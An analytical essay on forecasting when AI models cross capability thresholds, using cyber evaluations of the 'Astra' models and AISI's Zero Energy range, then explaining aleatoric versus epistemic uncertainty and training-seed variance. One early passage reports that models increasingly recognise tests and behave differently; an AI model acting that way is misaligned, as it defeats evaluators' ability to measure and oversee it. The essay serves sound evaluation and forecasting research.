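# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in forecasting AI capability thresholds

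## What does it mean to forecast an AI capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or a government has called for stronger safeguards. Examples include breaking into a company's network without human help and giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. Forecasters try to predict when an AI model will reach a threshold, and they are often wrong. Some of the error may come from chance (aleatoric uncertainty), and some from facts the forecaster lacked but could have had (epistemic uncertainty). The balance matters for policy because research can reduce only the epistemic part.

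Developers set most of the thresholds themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Many of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a certain step if a model turns out to have a certain ability. The steps vary widely in the versions that the *International AI Safety Report* compared. OpenAI had two levels, High and Critical, and promised to halt further development at Critical until its safeguards met a matching standard. Meta promised to stop development at its own Critical level, while Microsoft promised further review and mitigation. Few companies put a number on the risk they are willing to accept.

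Governments play a smaller part in setting thresholds. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to share information about risks in some cases, and the British government runs its own testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI).

### How developers test a model against a threshold

OpenAI's threshold for cybersecurity is a useful example because a model has crossed it. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks. The second is that, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a target with serious defences.

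Testers cannot check this directly without attacking real critical systems, so they run the model on benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks), put it in simulated networks, and ask experts to probe it by hand. These substitutes all have known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues point out that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and that experts finding nothing dangerous does not show that the danger is low.

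OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, was the first public warning. After a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to meet it. Astra had scored 100% on one benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material in training, so its staff built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests by experts, it also got through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI made its judgement by weighing all these results together, because no single score was decisive.

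### Why lead time matters

In the weeks before release, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, tightened security around the model and tested new protections. By September, Astra was refusing 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

But the August warning came from tests on a model that already existed. Lead time is the interval between a warning that a model will cross a threshold and the crossing itself, so OpenAI had roughly none. It did have time before *release*, which is useful but mostly to the company. A longer lead time would also help people outside the company, such as network owners, who need to fix their systems before attackers have the same tools. AISI similarly notes that the gap between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives defenders time to prepare.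 Once a dangerous open-weight model is released, nobody can recall it or keep its safeguards in place.

Acting early also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. A forecast that people have good reason to trust eases this dilemma.

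### The Zero Energy result

AISI ran its own test of the Astra models and reported the outcome on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range AISI has built. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to work its way through unaided, and this one imitates the systems of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers had left a weak route for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find a way in when nobody had planted one, on a network whose design had been through a security review.

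Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, not counting a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

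The test conditions limit what anyone can conclude. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, which suits a threshold about ability, but the results don't show what the public can do with the released product. The network had automated security controls but no active defenders, so the test doesn't show whether a model could escape notice. Thesis9 also describes a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as an attacker who already has a foothold.

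AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The setup error is the main reason for caution, because it gave the models part of the start of the attack, and OpenAI's wording covers an attack from start to finish. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. On the other hand, it thinks the models can probably do more than it measured.

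### The four parts of a threshold forecast

A usable forecast of an AI capability threshold has four parts: a definition of the ability, a test that stands in for it, a rule for what counts as a pass, and a date (or an amount of computing power) by which AI will pass. "AI will soon be able to hack companies" can't be scored because it specifies none of these precisely. Any of the four parts can introduce error, so a forecaster can be right about how fast AI is improving and still get the prediction wrong.

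OpenAI's definition uses the words "many", "hardened" and "novel" without giving numbers for any of them. Two forecasters could have had identical expectations of Astra and still disagreed about whether a network without active defenders is hardened. Either of OpenAI's conditions is enough, so a model that can't yet find unknown flaws in many real systems might still qualify by carrying out a new attack on a hardened target. A forecaster who considered only the first condition could therefore have named too late a date.

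The choice of test can matter even more. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on different challenges, using real software and hardware, and got much more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. (GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of the three lower levels, and also no Elite challenges.) A forecaster would therefore have seen GPT-6 Astra pass every time if the chosen test was Zero Energy, but fail if it was an Elite challenge. Oddly, the model also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Human labels may be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, which would make it harder to forecast from one level to the next.

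The Astra models passed Zero Energy on every attempt, so the choice of pass rule didn't affect the result. The rule had mattered in the spring for The Last Ones, an older and easier range of 32 steps. No model had finished that range until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that it completed 22 steps on average. A later version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Under a rule of "at least once", the April version passed. Under "more than half the time", only the later version passed, and under "every time", neither did.

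A pass rule also has to specify the level of elicitation, which is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and further training to bring out the best a model can do. According to Thesis9, AISI allows that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger text budget or different prompting, so its score of zero applies only to the level of elicitation used. Companies also act on less than a clear pass. The answer would be August 7 for a question about when OpenAI first "could not rule out" a Critical model, but September 1 for a question about when OpenAI confirmed one.

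Most people who forecast when AI will cross a capability threshold extend a trend. A common one is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies a stricter version, with success 80% of the time, to a set of cyber tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months.

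The difference is large when converted into a date. AISI put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours requires a thirtyfold increase, or about 4.9 doublings, which would take about 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one. But Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more, so a forecast based on either rate would have been more than a year late. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI described its curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction.

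A forecast can estimate how much computing power it will take to train a model that crosses the threshold, instead of the date of the crossing. If a company decides to pause, the date moves, but the computing power required need not change. However, governments and network owners plan by the calendar, so someone still has to forecast when a developer will use that much computing power.

### Wrong forecasts and unlucky ones

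Even when a forecast has all four parts, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether it was good. Suppose a forecaster gave a 30% chance that a model would solve Zero Energy by the end of 2026, and one did. That does not refute the forecast, because events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten.

The outcome provides some evidence for comparing rival forecasts. If the event happens, the outcome favours a 30% forecast over a 1% forecast by thirty to one, because the first gave the event thirty times the probability. It favours a 90% forecast over the 30% one by only three to one, which is weak evidence.

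Judging a forecaster fairly requires many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events they gave a 30% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who always gives the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about the particular case.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

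Forecasts of capability thresholds are hard to score this way because there are few thresholds and one strong model can cross several at once. Ten forecasts may therefore amount to little more than one independent trial.

Suppose the next model's chance of crossing a threshold is either 10% or 90%, and a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. The sensible forecast is 50%. Finding out which is correct would move the forecast to 10% or 90%. That would remove some of the forecaster's uncertainty, but there would still be a 10% chance of the less likely outcome.

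### The claim that some surprises are unforecastable

Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of the Zero Energy range, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range took five months to build, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that a model can manage more than doubles in that time. De Zoete's remark gives no probability, so nobody can score it. The surprise may also have been avoidable. OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical was public from September 1, and a forecaster who took it seriously had good reason to expect a model to defeat a hardened range. The same forecaster would have had much less evidence in the spring.

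Some people conclude from surprises like this one that certain dangerous capabilities will arrive in a way that no forecaster, however good, could have foreseen. AISI makes the more modest claim that its trend data do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. That claim covers one set of measurements, and a separate argument is needed to show that no evidence could ever have revealed the timing. The argument needed depends on what "could not have foreseen" means. It may mean that the outcome depended on chance, or that no calculation much shorter than training the model would have revealed it. In a weaker sense, it may mean that the facts were there but nobody had measured them, or that nobody thought to ask the question and so nobody gave the outcome a probability.

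If the claim is true, money and effort should go into preparation, such as building safeguards before anyone knows they will need them and keeping the authority to halt a training run at short notice. If it is false, much of that money and effort would do more good in better forecasting, with tests that start earlier in training and forecasts precise enough to score.

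## What separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and when is an error irreducible?

Judging whether a surprise could have been forecast requires distinguishing chance (aleatoric uncertainty) from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). *It's all in your head* (2026) traces the terms to *alea*, Latin for a game of dice, and *episteme*, Greek for knowledge.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might be equally unsure about both. They can look up *kichwa* in a dictionary (it means "head"), but no reference book can show how the coin will land.

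A probability on its own does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. One weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, while another may say 50% as a best guess from so little data that the true chance could be almost anything.

### Where the distinction comes from

ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* traces the terms to 17th-century philosophical writing. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether chance is anything more than ignorance. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. On this view, a coin toss is unpredictable only because nobody measures the throw precisely enough. The 20th-century statistician Bruno de Finetti held that every probability expresses a person's degree of belief. *It's all in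 your head* adopts this view, even where the cause of the uncertainty is random.

Even if all probabilities are degrees of belief, sorting them by cause can be useful when someone can delay a decision. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common argument that someone who must decide immediately needs only the overall probability. They reply that people can often postpone a decision or gather more information first. A developer who must either release a model tomorrow or never release it needs to know only the chance that it has crossed a threshold. If the developer can spend a month on tests first, it also needs to know whether the tests could change that chance.

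Machine-learning researchers widely adopted the distinction after 2017, when Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal described epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data can remove. Later researchers wanted to know when a system's uncertain predictions called for more training data. By 2024, about one new paper a day used one of the two terms in its title or abstract, according to *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025).

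### Why the label depends on the model

Two engineers, Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, drew the distinction in an influential paper, *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009). They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the older spelling) if the modeller sees none. The label therefore depends partly on the modeller's plans, and a modeller who calls an uncertainty aleatory is telling colleagues not to expect this piece of work to reduce it.

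The same uncertainty can be aleatoric under one model and epistemic under another. Someone who models a coin toss using only its two possible outcomes has to treat the result as chance. An engineer who also measures the speed, height and spin of the throw can predict some of what looked random. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about physics, where noise in a simple model may turn out to have structure in one that tracks more variables.

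In threshold forecasts too, whether an error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows. If a forecaster extends AISI's trend in time horizons, some models will land above the line and some below. Those gaps are noise to a forecaster who knows only the release dates. Some of them might become predictable if the forecaster also knew how much computing power each developer had used.

Kirchhof and colleagues give an example in which the label for the uncertainty changes within a single conversation. A user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The chatbot cannot remove the uncertainty if it can only answer, but it can if it is allowed to ask which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a large set of Google queries are similarly ambiguous.

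Researchers also disagree about errors that come from using the wrong type of model. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will miss in the same places however many points are collected. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data can't reduce it while the model stays a straight line, while others call it epistemic because a curve would fit better. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a team that treats the error as chance may never try the curve. A forecaster who assumes a constant doubling time while progress is speeding up is also using the wrong type of model, and could mistake the resulting error for chance in the same way.

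The label is not arbitrary, because once a modeller has specified which variables the model contains and which data they can collect, it is a matter of fact whether those data would reduce the uncertainty. But the label depends on those conditions, so it is a mistake to treat "aleatory" as a property of the outcome itself.

### How to divide one bit of uncertainty

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

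H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can have. An event that is certain to happen, or certain not to, has an entropy of 0. The total then splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy once the true chance is known + the rest.

The aleatoric part is the average entropy that would remain after learning the true chance. The rest is the epistemic part, or the mutual information between the true chance and the outcome, which is the average amount by which learning the true chance would reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

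Take the model whose chance of crossing a threshold is either 10% or 90%, with the two equally likely. The forecast is 50%, so the total uncertainty is H(0.5), or 1 bit. If the forecaster learned that the chance was 90%, the remaining entropy would be

H(0.9) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

By symmetry, the uncertainty would also be 0.469 bits if the chance were 10%. The aleatoric part is therefore 0.469 bits, and the epistemic part is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Slightly more than half of the total uncertainty comes from not knowing what kind of model the developer has built, which matters when deciding what research to fund.

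Other beliefs lead to the same 50% forecast but a different split:

| Belief about the chance of crossing | Forecast | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 50% | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Either 10% or 90%, equally likely | 50% | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Either 0% or 100%, equally likely | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

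Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) explain in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* why the total never changes. It depends only on the average of the possible chances, which is 50% in every row. A forecaster who publishes only "50%" therefore doesn't show whether the question is like a coin toss or could be answered by one good test.

The size of each part also depends on the scoring rule. Alamri and colleagues show that each scoring rule of a standard kind gives its own split. With the Brier score, the 50% forecast always scores 0.25. A forecaster who knew whether the chance was 10% or 90% would score 0.09 on average (0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 the other time). The epistemic part is therefore 0.16 of the 0.25, or 64%, whereas the entropy calculation gives 53%. Both figures are valid, so a claim such as "most of the uncertainty is chance" means little without a stated scoring rule.

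These figures also describe only the forecaster's beliefs. If the model's true chance of crossing is 99%, both possibilities the forecaster considered are wrong, and the 0.531 bits don't reflect that error. Alamri and colleagues put this kind of error into a separate term, which compares the average belief with the truth and so can't be calculated without already knowing the truth.

### Reducible by which data?

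Textbooks commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, and measure it with mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition and this measure can contradict each other.

The proof uses an invented world with two regions and one hidden fact, which is set by a fair coin toss. In the first region, every observation is a fresh coin toss, independent of the hidden fact. In the second, every observation reveals the hidden fact. All the training data come from the first region, and the task is to predict an observation in the second.

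A million observations from the uninformative region leave the forecast at 50%, but one observation from the informative region removes the uncertainty. By the entropy measure, the whole 1 bit is epistemic, because knowing the hidden fact would eliminate it. It can't be epistemic under the textbook definition, because more training data never reduces it.

Young's solution is to define reducibility relative to an acquisition class, meaning the kinds of new data the forecaster can collect. This gives three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the hidden fact is known. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data of the sort the forecaster already has. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from a different source.

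Young argues that reading the textbook definition loosely, so that "reducible" means reducible by some data or other, concedes the point, because the forecaster then has to specify which data. Many working systems also follow the definition literally. When their uncertainty is high, they request more examples of the kind they already have, which would waste money in the two-region world.

### Public scores and direct tests

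In a noisier version of the two-region world, observations from the informative region point to the wrong answer 10% of the time. This gives 0.469 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty, the same as in the threshold example.

Suppose the developer's new model is either strong or weak at breaking into networks. A strong model has a 90% chance of crossing the threshold, and a weak one has a 10% chance. The public sees only the model's scores on a subject such as school mathematics, where strong and weak models do equally well. These scores are like the uninformative region, so collecting more of them leaves the 0.531 bits unchanged.

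A direct test would be an intrusion task that a strong model passes 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. These probabilities imply that one such test would cut the epistemic part from 0.531 to 0.21 bits on average. Young gives a general upper limit on the average epistemic uncertainty left after any number of tests. With a 10% error rate, the limit after n tests is 0.6^n nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For five tests, this is 0.078 nats, or about 0.11 bits. The limit is loose, since the exact average is about 0.018 bits. The 0.469 bits of aleatoric uncertainty would remain however many tests the developer ran.

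This calculation assumes the tests fail independently. If all five shared a flaw, such as poor elicitation, they could all err in the same direction, and the uncertainty would fall more slowly.

Real public scores are rarely as uninformative as in this example. Young also covers the case in which a small share of the ordinary data is informative. If one public score in a thousand were as good as a direct test, a forecaster with 780 scores would still have at least 0.13 bits of epistemic uncertainty on average. Such scores eventually help reduce the uncertainty, but five direct tests would reduce it more than several hundred of them.

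A forecaster in this position may not realise that the data are the problem. If the uncertainty stays flat as more scores come in, the scores may be uninformative, or they may reduce the uncertainty too slowly for the improvement to be visible. Young shows that a significant fall in uncertainty can rule out the first explanation, but that a flat line cannot confirm it.

Agreement among forecasters is not a reliable guide either. Machine-learning researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several copies of a system from different random starting points and measuring how much they disagree. Young did this in the two-region world with groups of eight small neural networks. With more training, their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats to 0.00035, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats. The networks had all learned to predict 50%, which was the best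 available answer. A panel of human experts who have all read the same public scores could agree just as closely for the same reason.

New data can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and hides both. Seeing the first coin would not help predict the second, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about the second is all aleatoric relative to the first. Then a sensor shows that the coins match. The second coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, but seeing the first would now reveal it, so the full 1 bit has become epistemic.

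### The dispute over life outcomes

Sociologists have argued about irreducible error using real data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families in a long-running American study, including a child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. The teams had thousands of variables, gathered over many years, and could use any method. No team predicted any outcome accurately, and the best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with a few variables.

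In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the failure. They interviewed 40 of the families and split the prediction error mathematically into two parts. Learning error arises because researchers have limited data for working out how the variables relate to the outcome. Irreducible error would remain even if they knew that relationship perfectly. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

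Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to the word "irreducible". They argue that an error can be irreducible only relative to an information set, meaning everything the forecaster has available when making the forecast. The 160 teams all worked from the same survey, so their shared failure shows at most that the survey contained too little information. Yan and Rahal say newer studies that use government records, or essays that children wrote about themselves, are starting to reach high accuracy.

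They propose a finer breakdown, in which the true outcome is the sum of five terms:

true outcome = current prediction + gain from better-measured inputs + gain from a better-measured outcome + gain from a better model + chance.

The inputs to a threshold forecast are facts such as test scores and the computing power used in training. Forecasters may lack some of these and have wrong figures for others. Measuring outcomes accurately also matters because forecasters learn from past cases. If testers elicited an earlier AI model poorly and wrongly recorded that it could not do something, anyone who fits a trend to those results will inherit the mistake. A better forecasting model helps by getting the relationship between inputs and outcome right, for example by accounting for a shrinking doubling time. Yan and Rahal class the gains from better inputs, measurement and models as epistemic, and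 only the chance term as aleatoric.

Even the chance term depends on the question. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now. Similarly, predicting whether someone will have a child involves a different amount of chance than predicting when. Predicting whether any model will cross a capability threshold within two years may likewise involve much less chance than predicting the month in which the next model will cross it.

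Yan and Rahal also argue that nobody can know the true limit to prediction. Forecasters observe only their total error, and they cannot tell how much of it comes from chance and how much from ignorance that they have not yet remedied. They also cannot know what data people will be able to collect in future. For example, measuring the chemical marks that regulate genes has only recently become practical on a large scale.

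This is a good argument against concluding that an outcome was unforecastable just because everyone failed to forecast it, but it gives no reason to expect forecasts to improve. Yan and Rahal accept that some outcomes may be truly random and that some data may be impossible to collect. Much of Lundberg and colleagues' practical conclusion also still holds, because a researcher with only the survey cannot do much better by switching to a more sophisticated algorithm.

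A successful attempt to reduce the error is more informative than a failed one. If a new method reliably halves the error, at least half of the old error was not due to chance. Repeated trials would also help, but while nobody can rerun a family's life from the same starting point, AI developers can train the same model more than once.

### The case for dropping the distinction

Some researchers would rather replace the two terms. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the popular definitions contradict each other. One of their main examples is a belief split between a low and a high probability, as in the 10% or 90% case. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement consider this belief highly uncertain, because the two possibilities imply such different predictions. Those who measure it by how many possibilities remain see almost no epistemic uncertainty, because the forecaster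 has narrowed the chance to two values. A third group looks at how much training data lies close to the case being predicted, and would say that the example does not give enough information to tell.

The disagreement is about ranking as well as size. By the entropy measure, a belief split evenly between a 10% chance and a 90% chance has nearly twice the epistemic uncertainty of a belief in which every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Researchers who count possibilities would rank the second belief as more uncertain.

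Attempts to separate the two kinds in practice have also gone badly. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, who compared estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from a wide range of methods. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 (where 1 means an identical ordering), so in practice they measured much the same thing. This is evidence against the current estimators, but a better one might still separate the two kinds.

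Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two terms are too few for the four or more quantities researchers use them to describe. These include how unsure a system is, how much of that uncertainty new data would remove, how accurate the system is, and how much the data themselves vary. One of these can be high when another is low. For example, a system may be very confident and very wrong, and a forecaster may be torn between 10% and 90% even though the model is certain to cross the threshold.

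The alternative proposed by Bickford Smith and colleagues starts from a decision and a loss function, which measures how bad each mistake would be. Uncertainty is then the loss a person expects, given their beliefs, from their best available action. The reducible part is how much that expected loss would fall, on average, with unlimited new data. Calculating it requires specifying the loss function, the method for learning from data, and the policy for acquiring data. Since nobody has unlimited data, they recommend asking how much a realistic amount would help.

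Some researchers do not accept that the old terms have failed. Alamri and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sale and colleagues that calls the dichotomy "meaningful and indispensable" in its title and blames the trouble on the limits of current mathematical frameworks. Alamri and colleagues think that many of the rival measures are compatible, because they follow from different scoring rules. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, would keep the distinction but say that current methods omit one part of epistemic uncertainty, the error from using a model of the wrong form.

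Even the critics keep much of the distinction. Kirchhof and colleagues would still use both words as rough descriptions, provided that authors define them each time, and they think the distinction helps in choosing which data to collect. Bickford Smith and colleagues still separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty, and their data-acquisition policy serves much the same purpose as Young's acquisition class. The critics reject using a label without stating its conditions. None of their objections applies to a statement such as "given the public scores, and with no access to the model, nobody could have done better than 50%", because it specifies both the information set and the acquisition class.

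### Four meanings of "unforecastable in principle"

The entropy calculation relies on two assumptions that often fail for real forecasters. The first is that the forecaster has already worked out everything that follows from what they know. Someone with a complete description of a long calculation may still have no idea of the answer until a computer finishes it, even though nothing about it is random and no fact is missing.

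The other is a complete list of possible outcomes. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) argues that an outcome missing from the list does not widen a forecast's error bars, because the forecast does not include it. Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote the essay's prose, but the argument does not depend on who wrote it. A forecaster can divide the uncertainty about whether a model will cross a given threshold into aleatoric and epistemic parts, but cannot do so for an ability that nobody has thought of.

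With these two cases added, the four possible meanings of the claim that no forecaster could have foreseen a capability are:

- The uncertainty was aleatoric, so it would have remained even for someone who fully understood how the developer trained and tested the model.
- The training was computationally irreducible, which means that no much shorter method would have revealed its outcome.
- The uncertainty was mechanism-reducible, but nobody had made the measurements that would have reduced it.
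- The outcome was the answer to an unposed question, one missing from every forecaster's list.

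## How much of the error comes from chance in training and testing?

Chance usually changes a language model's average scores by only a few points, but it can affect whether a small model gains a particular ability. When experimenters retrain a model and change only the random numbers, the copies tend to have similar averages, but on some tasks some copies succeed and the rest fail completely.

Chance affects results in four main ways. In training, a random seed (the number that starts a computer's random-number generator) determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. The hardware can also round numbers differently from one run to the next. During a test, a model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so its answers vary. It can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly by luck.

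### Runs that differ only in their seed

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so a jump between two sizes may come from the larger size or from chance in a single training run. To separate the two, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models at each size.

Zhao and colleagues trained models on two tasks, using 200 random seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting models were trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 and tested on sequences of 60. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned the general method and one of runs that had not.

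Progress can look sudden because runs fall into these clusters. A researcher whose run falls in the low cluster at one size and in the high cluster at the next will see a breakthrough. Another researcher, with the same data and settings, may see steady improvement. In the counting task, seed 93 gave a sharp jump and seed 205 gave nearly a straight line.

As the addition models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs appeared abruptly. Zhao and colleagues interpret this abrupt change as marking the minimum size for learning the task, which is smaller than the size at which most runs succeed. When they made the counting models wider, the share of successful runs fell before it rose again.

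Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues partly reset an existing one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained it further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

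When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or more. When the questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters had no cluster near zero at 10%, but it also made five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller model.

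Sceptics of sudden abilities argue that the jumps come from marking answers as right or wrong, which hides partial progress. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with loss, a continuous measure that rises as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The two clusters remained at the 10% mixture. A dip test, which measures how far results depart from a distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001, strong evidence against a single peak. The loss on the training text, however, had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds.

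This is good evidence that chance can split runs into successes and failures, but random guessing scores 25% on a four-option exam, so many of the "successful" copies had learned little more than to answer in the required format. All 80 copies also started with most of their weights from the same trained model, so the experiment doesn't show how much 80 complete training runs would vary. The models were also far smaller than those companies test against capability thresholds.

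Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided the partial reset in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* by examining ten complete training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open language models. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Models with different seeds learned the task at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

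Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. The ability appeared when the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to use, learned a pattern needed for the task. Copying that pattern into a version of the model saved just before the jump produced much of the ability early. The seed therefore seems to affect how soon the model learns the pattern. Baherwani and colleagues used simple tasks and leave open whether the result extends to larger models and more complex abilities.

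### Why average scores are steadier

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports more reassuring results from 50 training runs at the same five model sizes. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, with only two outliers, both runs at 410 million parameters in which training had become unstable.

The two Pythia results are compatible because models trained from different seeds can get nearly the same average score with noticeably different sets of correct answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of such models on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was only about 0.5.

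Studies of somewhat larger models mostly find small differences in averages:

- Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports swings of 2 to 4 points in the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters.
- At 3 billion parameters, three seeds gave averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026).
- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The standard deviation across three seeds was 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion parameters and about 0.5 or less at 32 billion.

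Even large models can give unstable results. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the random seed when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model affected accuracy more than any tested change to the data or training method. That model sends each word through only part of its network, which may have amplified the effect.

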